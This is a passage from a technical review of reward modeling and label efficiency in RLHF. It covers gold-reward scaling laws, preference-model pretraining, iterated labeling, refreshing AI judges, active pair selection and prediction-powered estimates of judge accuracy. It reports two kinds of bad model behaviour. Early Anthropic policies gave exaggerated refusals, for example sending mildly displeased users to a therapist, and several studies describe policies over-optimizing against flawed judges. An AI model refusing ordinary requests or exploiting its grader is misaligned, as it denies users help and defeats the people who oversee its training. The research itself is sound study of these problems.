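Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of responses each proxy chose from and recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached at any number.

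They fitted several formulas of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation each formula accounts for. They generated the noisy labels by drawing each one at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| f(M) | 0.6B proxy, exact labels | 0.6B proxy, noisy labels | 1.7B proxy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √ln M | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
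| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the square root of ln M also fitted the larger proxies well, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the best KL-penalized policy, computed as a weighted average over the 8,192 responses, but they did not train a policy.

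The results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √ln M from ln M. The difference between those two was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, but it was for the larger proxies with exact labels. The two formulas give different predictions for larger datasets. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, the √ln M formula predicts a further improvement of about 85% of that seen between 600 and 300,000, while the ln M formula predicts about 111%.

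The fits also include a free constant, a, so they test the curve's shape but not the predicted size of the gain. The paper reports no fit for the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked, so the advice about K has less direct support than the law for M.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, since the purpose of a reward model is to use labels to judge responses nobody has rated. In the experiments, the proxies scored only responses to new prompts. The labels would not have helped with these responses if rewards had been independent. They did help, because good responses to different prompts share features. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well labels carry over from one prompt to another.

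Shared features can also push the gain above the ceiling. Suppose a developer knows that the reward depends only on length, but not whether shorter or longer is better. One error-free comparison is enough to find out, and the policy can then pick the best of any number of responses. The formula would limit the gain from that comparison to 1.5σ. For reward models that generalize, the experiments are therefore better evidence for the law than the proof is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's guarantee allows for shared features, and under it the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√M instead.

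The square root in the law comes from assuming that rewards follow a normal distribution. If the frequency of high rewards fell only exponentially, the best of many responses would improve in proportion to ln M. If responses could only pass or fail, the gain would stop once the policy could reliably find one that passed. The researchers found that gold scores for all four prompts they examined had longer tails on the low side than a normal distribution. The law still fitted well, at least up to 300,000 comparisons.

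The model also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. With adaptive collection, the developer could keep comparing the current winner with a new response. A million error-free comparisons would then find the best of about a million responses instead of the best of 1,414. The winner's reward would average about 4.9σ above the mean instead of 3.3σ, still below the ceiling.

The experiments increased the number of labels by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so they don't show whether the gain came from more comparisons or from more varied prompts. The gold reward was also simulated, and the noisy labels contained random errors but no mistakes that most labelers share. More labels don't correct shared mistakes, so with human labelers the benefit to users might level off much earlier than the law predicts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences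 and trained policies to future work.

### Pretraining on votes people have already cast

If extra labels bring so little, a developer may do better by improving the reward model before training it on the labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic added a second stage of pretraining, called preference model pretraining. They trained models on millions of pairs from public sources before fine-tuning them on the comparisons for a particular task. The pairs came from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

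The researchers fine-tuned models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on summary comparisons, a commonsense test and five ethics datasets. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy for models larger than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

The models did better when the extra stage taught them less about exact rankings. For each pair in which A beat B, the researchers created two new examples. In one, A labeled "good" beat A labeled "bad", and in the other, B labeled "bad" beat B labeled "good". Training on these examples instead of the original rankings raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and by about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model trained on the original rankings has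 to unlearn some of them when the new task ranks text differently.

In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University tested how far this approach could scale. They collected 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, then measured how well the models predicted other kinds of preference.

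The results depended on what the tests measured:

- At every model size, more training data made the models better at rejecting well-written answers that contained planted errors or missed the question.
- On coding, math, knowledge and following instructions, where answers have objective standards, only the largest model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder tests.
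- On subjective preferences, more data did not help at any size. The tests used Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators' labels and GPT-4's labels, and errors soon stopped falling or even began to rise.

Style may be part of the reason. Early in training, the models relied too much on length. They were right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. Further training improved the second figure without lowering the first. As the models relied less on style, they seemed to do worse on tests whose labels rewarded it. Correcting for length and formatting greatly changed the results for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, but the corrected results still did not improve with more training. The correction made little difference for the trained annotators' labels, so style does not explain the lack of progress on those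 labels.

### How many labels pretraining can replace

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on three existing preference datasets, with and without the extra pretraining. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's style-corrected accuracy, first without the extra pretraining and then with it.

| Fine-tuning data | Code | Chatbot Arena votes | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 60.8% → 69.3% | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.4% → 70.3% |
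| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 67.3% → 70.2% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 69.6% → 68.4% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 72.2% → 73.5% | 68.1% → 68.9% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

Pretraining helped most with the smallest dataset. On code and Chatbot Arena votes, 7,000 pairs with pretraining gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it. But the datasets differ in more than size (for example, trained annotators labeled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback), so this comparison doesn't show that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 14. On harmlessness, the model trained on 800,000 pairs did worst, with or without pretraining, which shows that a large dataset can be a poor fit for a particular goal.

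The benefit carried over to policy training. The team trained two reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one with the extra pretraining, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. On the company's own tests, the extra pretraining raised QwQ-32B's score from 56.6 to 64.5 in coding, from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing, and from 60.1 to 62.4 in math.

Extra votes most consistently improved the reward models' ability to recognize errors and correct answers, but developers increasingly have other ways to check for these. Wang and colleagues note that programs can now check much of the work in math and coding, and that looking up sources can help check facts. They consider reward models indispensable for subjective judgments, but expect better ways of collecting and modeling preferences to bring more progress there than additional pretraining data.

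Reward models can be trained on data other than votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) proposes pretraining them to distinguish between policies, and reports that this approach also improves with scale.

### Reward models trained without human labels

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without human judgments. They split math-related web pages into passages, each with a 512-token beginning and a 1,024-token continuation. The reward model learned to score the true continuation of each beginning above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without any labeling. The researchers also penalized very large scores, because a few extreme errors could cause best-of-n to select a bad response.

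Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 percentage points. The gain reached 16.1 points on math questions and was smaller on safety. When the researchers split passages only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain fell to 0.8 points. The researchers think the passages in each batch were then less closely related, which made the wrong continuations too easy to reject.

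The resulting models were still much less accurate than the best ones trained on labels. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Reward-V2, which used human and AI labels to train a Llama model of the same size, scored 74.7. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better, at 57.0, but it started from a model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so it still relied on earlier human judgment.

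Fan and colleagues used this Qwen reward model to train a small Llama policy on difficult math problems. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, close to the 43.9% it reached with the better of two Skywork reward models. But accuracy also rose to 39.9% with a control version of the Qwen reward model that had a randomly initialized scoring head and no reward-model training. Learning from web text therefore accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. A larger policy started at 42.3% and reached 43.7% with the Qwen reward model, 42.8% with the control, and 46.5% with the better Skywork model.

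The method may also save little money compared with AI feedback, because the researchers estimate that GPT-4o could label about 849,000 existing pairs for roughly $2,000. Web text is most useful for teaching a reward model to recognize coherent reasoning. It is much less informative about taste, because the true continuation of a passage is what one author happened to write next, and a reader might have preferred something shorter.

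## Choosing and refreshing labels during training

Adding labels to a fixed dataset brings ever smaller gains, but a developer can also choose when to collect labels and which outputs to label. These choices affect whether the fourth premise holds, that a small further supply of labels is enough to notice and repair the judge's failures. A developer who notices a failure still needs to know how many new labels it will take to correct it.

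### Training in rounds

A developer can repair a judge during training by pausing to have people label some of the policy's current outputs, then updating the judge with those labels before resuming. Researchers call these on-policy labels because they concern the current policy's outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model becomes unreliable at high scores because it learned from the starting policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores. Labeling better outputs supplies the missing data, but repeating the process is slow and expensive.

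*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale version at Anthropic that produced the HH-RLHF comparisons. Crowdworkers talked with language models, most with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the team trained new reward models on all the comparisons so far, trained new policies against them, and gave those policies to the crowdworkers to talk to. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once.

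The refreshed policies were clearly better, but they had also learned from about 20% more data and had better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies on helpfulness. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The second policy's reward model learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early responses, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. With equal numbers of labels, the improvement must have come from which responses people had labeled. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of labeling the refreshed policies' responses from that of labeling the best of several.

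Labels on better responses are also harder to predict. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out choices between early responses, 70% between best-of-several responses, and 67% between responses from the refreshed policies. Some of this decline is probably because labelers also find good responses harder to tell apart.

Collecting new labels doesn't help if crowdworkers are asked the wrong question. At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive message, such as telling a user who expressed slight displeasure to see a therapist. These policies already scored near the top of the labeled data's range for harmlessness. The team considered collecting more harmlessness comparisons, but saw that if refusing to answer counts as the least harmful response, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. The crowdworkers had been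 trying to provoke harmful behavior and picking the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few thoughtful replies, such as ones that explain what is wrong with the request. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds of RLHF with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for controlled experiments of this kind. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. However, with some ways of choosing the policy's starting point for each round, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Stopping in time may therefore matter, because a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy already over-optimized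 against a worse one.

Few developers can collect human labels every week. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider this infeasible for most open-source projects, so they train a preference model on public datasets and use it to label the policy's new outputs. These labels are on-policy but contain no new human judgment.

### Refreshing the judge's instructions

Ye and Benton ran this loop with a stronger language model in place of the human expert. Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on 500 suggested topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for about 300 proposals from two training programs for AI safety researchers. The stronger model wrote a critique of each output and scored it from 0 to 100.

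Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. These gains count as 100%, but the endpoint is somewhat arbitrary because the researchers stopped each run by hand when the policy's outputs began to lose variety. With only the expert's instructions, the judge recovered 8% of the gain on stories and 39% on plans, or about 3 and 7 points.

The researchers first tried to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions. For stories, each round went as follows:

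1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert grades some of them.
2. The expert model studies ten graded stories, compares its own grades with the judge's, and writes a rubric meant to bring the two closer together. It does this 20 times, producing 20 rubrics.
3. The judge tries each rubric on 800 stories that the expert has graded. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert are used together for training.
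4. The policy trains, with regular checks by the expert. When the expert's average score has fallen noticeably, a new round begins.

Recovering 35% on stories took four rounds and about 3,000 expert grades, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, the judge gave close to the highest possible score even with new rubrics, so it had little room to reward further improvement. On plans, the method recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples, which was no better than the judge did with its original instructions.

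Showing the judge complete examples of the expert's grading worked less well than rubrics. The judge often agreed closely with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gain with around 5,000 expert samples, but the same approach did not help with plans.

### Refreshing the judge's weights

Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. In the largest version for stories, the judge first learned from 20,000 graded stories, then from another 10,000 after every 800 training steps. The smallest version started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps. The table shows how much of the gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert samples it used than direct training.

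| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller versions | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, largest version | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, with a smaller saving |

Like the 50-fold figure, the 20-fold figure overstates the savings because it counts every sample in direct training's full run. The smaller versions for stories might have recovered more if training had not become unstable in later rounds.

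In every version, each update used half as many expert samples as the judge's initial training, so three updates would have taken more samples than the initial training did. The fourth premise calls for a small further supply of labels, but these amounts are small only compared with scoring every output.

The new labels improved the judge itself. When Ye and Benton trained new story policies from scratch, the judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round judge, whose labels covered only the starting policy's outputs, did not. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's, so a test on those outputs would not have shown which judge was better. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training.

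### Written feedback and scores

The researchers also fine-tuned a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the largest version. It predicted the score directly, without writing any text. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but within 200 steps the policy was over-optimizing against it again.

One explanation is that a score gives little information about why a story is good or bad. A story might get a 55 because the plot makes no sense or because every sentence contains a cliché. A critique identifies the fault, so the judge can check for it in stories unlike those the expert graded.

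The experiment doesn't quite isolate the value of the critiques, because the judge that learned from them also wrote out its reasoning before scoring. Its advantage may have come partly from that extra computation. A judge trained on scores that also reasoned before scoring would have been a useful comparison.

Another test left out the scores instead. The researchers showed the judge a story with the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the judge to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain with the amount of data used in the smallest version, and adding the expert's scores made no difference. This is useful for human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves a 61 or a 64. Even the stand-in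 expert's score typically changed by four or five points when it graded the same story again.

Training on critiques still requires a large first batch. Fine-tuning on too few made the story judge agree with the expert less than before, so Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands. They ran each method only once or twice and studied only these two tasks.

### Predicting whether a judge will help

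Ye and Benton chose between rubrics using advantage correlation, which let them estimate how useful a judge would be without running reinforcement learning each time. An output's advantage is how far its score is above or below the average for outputs to the same prompt. They calculated the correlation between the judge's advantages and the expert's for each prompt, then averaged over prompts.

Suppose the policy writes four stories on one topic:

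| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Judge's score | Judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −15 | 70 | −5 |
| B | 60 | −5 | 60 | −15 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 15 | 90 | 15 |

The judge scores the stories ten points higher on average and ranks A and B in the wrong order. Multiplying the two advantages for each story and summing the products gives 75 + 75 + 25 + 225 = 400. The squared advantages sum to 500 for each grader, so the correlation is 400/500, or 0.8. The ten-point difference doesn't affect the correlation, which is appropriate because training compares only outputs to the same prompt.

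The measure comes from an approximation of what one training step does. Write A_judge for the judge's advantage, and suppose the step changes each output's probability π(y|x) by η × π(y|x) × A_judge(x, y), where η is a small number. An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The change in the expert's average score is then

change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × A_judge).

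The judge's advantages for a prompt average to zero, so replacing the expert's score with the expert's advantage gives the same result. In the example, the average product is 400/4 = 100, so the expert's score should rise by about 100η. If the correlation were negative, training would lower the expert's score.

In practice, the approximation nearly always predicted an improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. One reason may be that a policy can get worse very suddenly, for instance by becoming incoherent or writing far too much. The correlation also describes only the policy's current outputs, and it declined as training moved the policy toward outputs the judge had not learned to grade. The judges that had seen complete examples of the expert's grading had high correlations at the start but still failed early.

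Measuring the correlation well takes around a thousand expert samples, which is a large share of a small label budget. The correlation was most useful for choosing between judges made in the same way, such as two rubrics, where the judge with the higher correlation usually led to more improvement.

### Choosing pairs by what the reward model doesn't know

Ye and Benton normally chose outputs to label by random sampling. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether choosing more carefully would reduce the number of labels needed. Gemini Nano, a small language model that stayed fixed throughout, generated 100 responses to each prompt, and an algorithm picked two of them for a simulated labeler to compare. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 new responses.

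A simple way to choose which responses to label is to prefer those that the reward model scores highly. This was the best method that used a single reward model, but if the model wrongly scored a good response low, the algorithm seldom selected that response for labeling again, so the mistake was hard to correct. The other methods used an ensemble of ten small networks and treated their disagreement as a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. One of these, infomax, picked the pair whose outcome the networks disagreed about most. It did very well early but later fell behind, perhaps because it used labels on responses that were uncertain but unlikely to be the best.

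Double Thompson sampling worked best. It draws two of the ten networks at random and compares the response that each scores highest, so both responses have some chance of being the best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended this work at Google DeepMind to a policy that learns during labeling. The experiments started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 200,000 prompts on subjects including writing, coding and science. The offline baseline collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses, fitted a reward model, and then trained the policy. The new method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

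Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each response. Before this addition, the signal was the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response would beat another response, minus one half.

To choose pairs, the method has the policy write 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which all take the same large model's representation of the text as input, predicts the outcome of each comparison. Each network adds its output to that of a fixed random network. Training should make these sums similar on responses like the labeled ones, while the random networks keep them different elsewhere. The method then sends the pair whose predicted outcomes have the highest variance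 for labeling.

A pair can be a close call even when the networks' predictions are identical. Suppose four networks all give response A a 50% chance of beating B. They all predict that labelers will be divided, so the variance is 0 and another label would teach them little. Now suppose they give C a 10%, 90%, 10% and 90% chance of beating D. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would support two of the predictions over the other two. A single reward model that predicted 50% for both pairs could not tell them apart. In one example from the paper, the method chose between pairs of answers about the sentiment of a comment. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the lowest was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", where a label would have been wasted.

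With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy performed as well as one trained offline on 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including frequent updates and the affirmative nudge, not just the choice of pairs. The offline method used no labels on improved responses, so it was not a strong baseline.

### Simulated labelers

Both Google DeepMind studies used simulated labelers. In the 2026 study, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored the two responses, and a random draw from the Bradley-Terry probability decided which one won. The simulator was much larger than the policy, which made its preferences too complex for the policy to represent exactly. But all its choices came from one consistent scoring rule plus random variation, whereas people differ in taste. Comparisons chosen because their labels are hard for the reward model to predict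 might often be ones on which people disagree.

The same simulator also measured the results, so the study shows how quickly the method learns the simulator's preferences but not how well those preferences match people's.

A simulator also returns labels immediately. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 313 updates. If labels arrived in weekly batches, as in a typical vendor contract, they would take six years. A developer would have to use much larger batches or keep labelers on hand throughout training, and either could reduce the saving. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that collected 25,600 labels at a time and retrained everything after each batch. It did better than offline training but not as well as the full method.

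### A thousandfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow with scale, so that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. To estimate this, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate approaches 100% faster when b is larger. For offline training, the estimate extends the curve from about 200,000 labels to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the data covers.

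The result depends heavily on b, so a fairly small error in the fitted slopes could change it several times over. If the saving is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the formula implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 instead of 1,000.

Even if the estimate is right, a thousandfold saving in labels may bring only a modest improvement in quality. Suppose the gain from offline labels grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number, as Aouad and colleagues found. Going from a million labels to a billion then multiplies the gain by

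√(ln 1,000,000,000 / ln 1,000,000) = √1.5, or about 1.22.

A method that matched a billion offline labels with a million would therefore produce a gain about 22% larger than offline training on the same million. By the same calculation, the tenfold reduction at 20,000 labels corresponds to a gain about 11% larger. The reduction in labels looks large because additional offline labels add so little at that scale.

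The law applies when the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't limit a method that chooses each pair based on earlier answers. It also describes gold reward rather than win rate, so the 22% doesn't directly show how often people would prefer one policy to the other.

Whether saving labels is worthwhile depends on what the developer is short of. If labels cost $16 each, roughly what the lawyers' judgments cost, reaching the same quality with 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 saves about $2.9 million. A developer who has already paid for 200,000 labels and wants a much better policy has less to gain.

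### Why selection doesn't always help

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs carefully. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using fresh labels from AI judges during training. Their selection method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. These policies won about as often as those trained on random pairs, and sometimes less often. Each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

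The selection method seemed to prevent some large drops in accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with a weak judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when it trained on selected pairs. But the results varied greatly between runs, and the differences were much smaller for stronger starting models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative because a modern policy's own answers are varied, and that strong pretraining leaves little for selection to add. Choosing pairs with a large difference in implicit reward may also be part of the reason for the small benefit. The policy is already confident about which answer is better in such pairs, so it learns little from a label unless the label contradicts it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the reward gap is proportional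 to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 when the answers are equally good and about 0.0025 when the gap is 6, so estimating a gap of 6 as precisely as a gap of zero takes about 100 times as many labels.

This loss of information also appears in the theory. In *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the number of labels earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, whether or not those methods choose their pairs actively. This is a particular problem for questions with objectively correct answers, where one response can be far better than another. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that their own method needs a number of labels that grows only polynomially with that range.

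Oh and colleagues also differed from the Google DeepMind work in using no separate reward model, so they had no ensemble to show where reward estimates were uncertain. When Asghari and colleagues tried training without a reward model, the results were not competitive with their online method. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that active selection does make preference data more efficient. Even with an ensemble, though, active selection can do worse than random choice, as it did on some tasks in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, which chose pairs by the disagreement of three reward models.

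Ye and Benton also tested ways of choosing graded outputs from a pool of about 100 to use in the judge's instructions. One method chose outputs whose scores varied widely when the judge graded them ten times. Another chose outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed most, which required the expert to grade the whole pool first. Neither produced better judges than random choice. Two sets of instructions based on the same examples differed more than the selection methods did on average.

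Selection could help much less here than in the work of Asghari and colleagues, where it determined thousands of comparisons that changed the reward model's weights. The judge's instructions could use only five to ten graded outputs, and the wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of outputs. The kind of label probably matters too. Comparing two nearly identical answers provides almost no information, so avoiding such pairs saves a lot of labeling effort, whereas a long critique of almost any story reveals something about the expert's standards.

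Repeated grading is also a poor way to find a judge's consistent errors. A judge that overrates every florid story will do so all ten times, so the method would skip the stories that most need the expert's correction. Ye and Benton did not report testing selection on their fine-tuned judges, which learned from thousands of samples and might have benefited more.

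## Checking an AI judge with a small set of human labels

Fresh human labels can correct a judge, but the developer first has to notice that it needs correcting. People can check a random sample of the policy's outputs, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine a few human labels with many verdicts from the judge. Most of this work concerns pass-or-fail verdicts and aims to estimate the pass rate, the share of outputs that people would pass.

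### Why high agreement is not enough

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with people on most answers and still give a misleading pass rate, because its mistakes may mostly go in one direction. Suppose a judge matches people's verdicts 85% of the time, and people would pass 70% of a policy's answers. If all the judge's mistakes are bad answers that it passes, its pass rate is 85%. If they are all good answers that it fails, its pass rate is 55%. In general, a judge with agreement r can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, unless the true rate is too close to 0% or 100% to leave room for an error that large.

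Comparing two models is no safer, since the judge may be too lenient with one and too strict with the other. If the judge agrees with human labels 85% of the time on each model, the developer can be sure of the order only if the true pass rates differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so being sure of their order would require agreement above 99%.

A judge weaker than the models it ranks can even reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same questions right plus another 5% of the set, and model B gets them right plus another 10%. The models differ from the judge only on those extra questions, where it marks their correct answers wrong. It therefore gives A 95% and B 90%, when their true scores are 85% and 90%. Real models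 don't improve on one another so neatly. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the general-knowledge test MMLU, graded ten leading models on it, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

### Prediction-powered inference

A method called prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct the judge's average. The judge grades a large set of outputs, and both people and the judge grade a small random sample. Then

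estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the small set.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 summaries. In a separate sample of 200, people pass 148 (74%) and the judge passes 164 (82%). The judge was 8 points too lenient on the sample, so we subtract 8 points from 80% and estimate that people would pass 72% of the summaries. This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is or why it errs, as long as both sets are random samples of the same outputs.

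A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Suppose that, in the sample, the judge passed 24 summaries that people failed and failed 8 that people passed, so that it agreed with people 84% of the time. The estimate then has a standard error of 2.8 points, barely better than the 3.1 points from the 200 human labels alone. With more disagreement, it would be worse. A refined version therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

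estimate = human average on the small set + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 74 − 0.62 × 2, or 72.8%. The estimate is lower than the human average because the judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the large set. This suggests that the sample contained slightly better summaries by chance. The standard error falls to 2.6 points, which makes the 200 labels as informative as about 285 would be without the judge.

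### How many labels a judge saves

The size of this saving follows from a short calculation. Write H for the human verdict and J for the judge's. If the large set is big enough for the judge's average on it to be practically exact, the variance of the estimate with n human labels is

[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(H, J)/Var(J), where it equals

Var(H) × (1 − ρ²) / n.

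Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts. Human labels alone give a variance of Var(H)/n, so each human label used with the judge is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. That is about 2 when ρ = 0.7, about 5 when ρ = 0.9, and about 50 when ρ = 0.99. The judge can account for only a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts, however many verdicts it gives. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on random samples, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can save more labels.

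High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes 90% at random agrees with them 82% of the time, and its average pass rate is also correct. But its correlation with people's verdicts is zero, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge in the summary example had a correlation of only 0.55 despite its 84% agreement.

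### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem says that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. (Formally, the judge's agreement with the true verdicts must be at least 50% and no higher than the model's pass rate.)

To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge misjudges 10 of the 100. The judge is most useful if it marks all 10 wrong answers as wrong, along with 10 right ones. Even then, an answer it marks as wrong is as likely to be right as wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. As the model and the judge both improve, the best possible factor approaches 2 but never passes it, because the judge's mistakes remain at least as common as the model's wrong answers.

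In practice the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, judges saved less than half the labels, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the savings came close to half for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then saved slightly more than half the labels when it judged Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate, but still less than half when it judged Claude 3.5. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels.

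The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Larger savings are possible where checking is much easier, or where there are enough labels to train a specialized judge. The theorem also limits only the unbiased measurement of a model, not what a policy can learn from the judge. A judge that scores every answer 10 points too high gives a badly wrong average but doesn't harm training. A policy can even learn from a judge less accurate than itself, provided the judge's mistakes don't favor the worse outputs.

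### How large a failure a small sample can reveal

The number of labels a developer needs depends much more on the size of the decline they want to detect than on the judge. Suppose people pass 75% of one version's outputs, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a decline in the next version at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall of 20 percentage points takes about 85 human labels per version, a fall of 5 points about 1,250, and a fall of 2 points about 7,500. A judge that halves these numbers is useful, but the developer would still need a large set of about 3,750 human labels per version to detect a 2-point fall.

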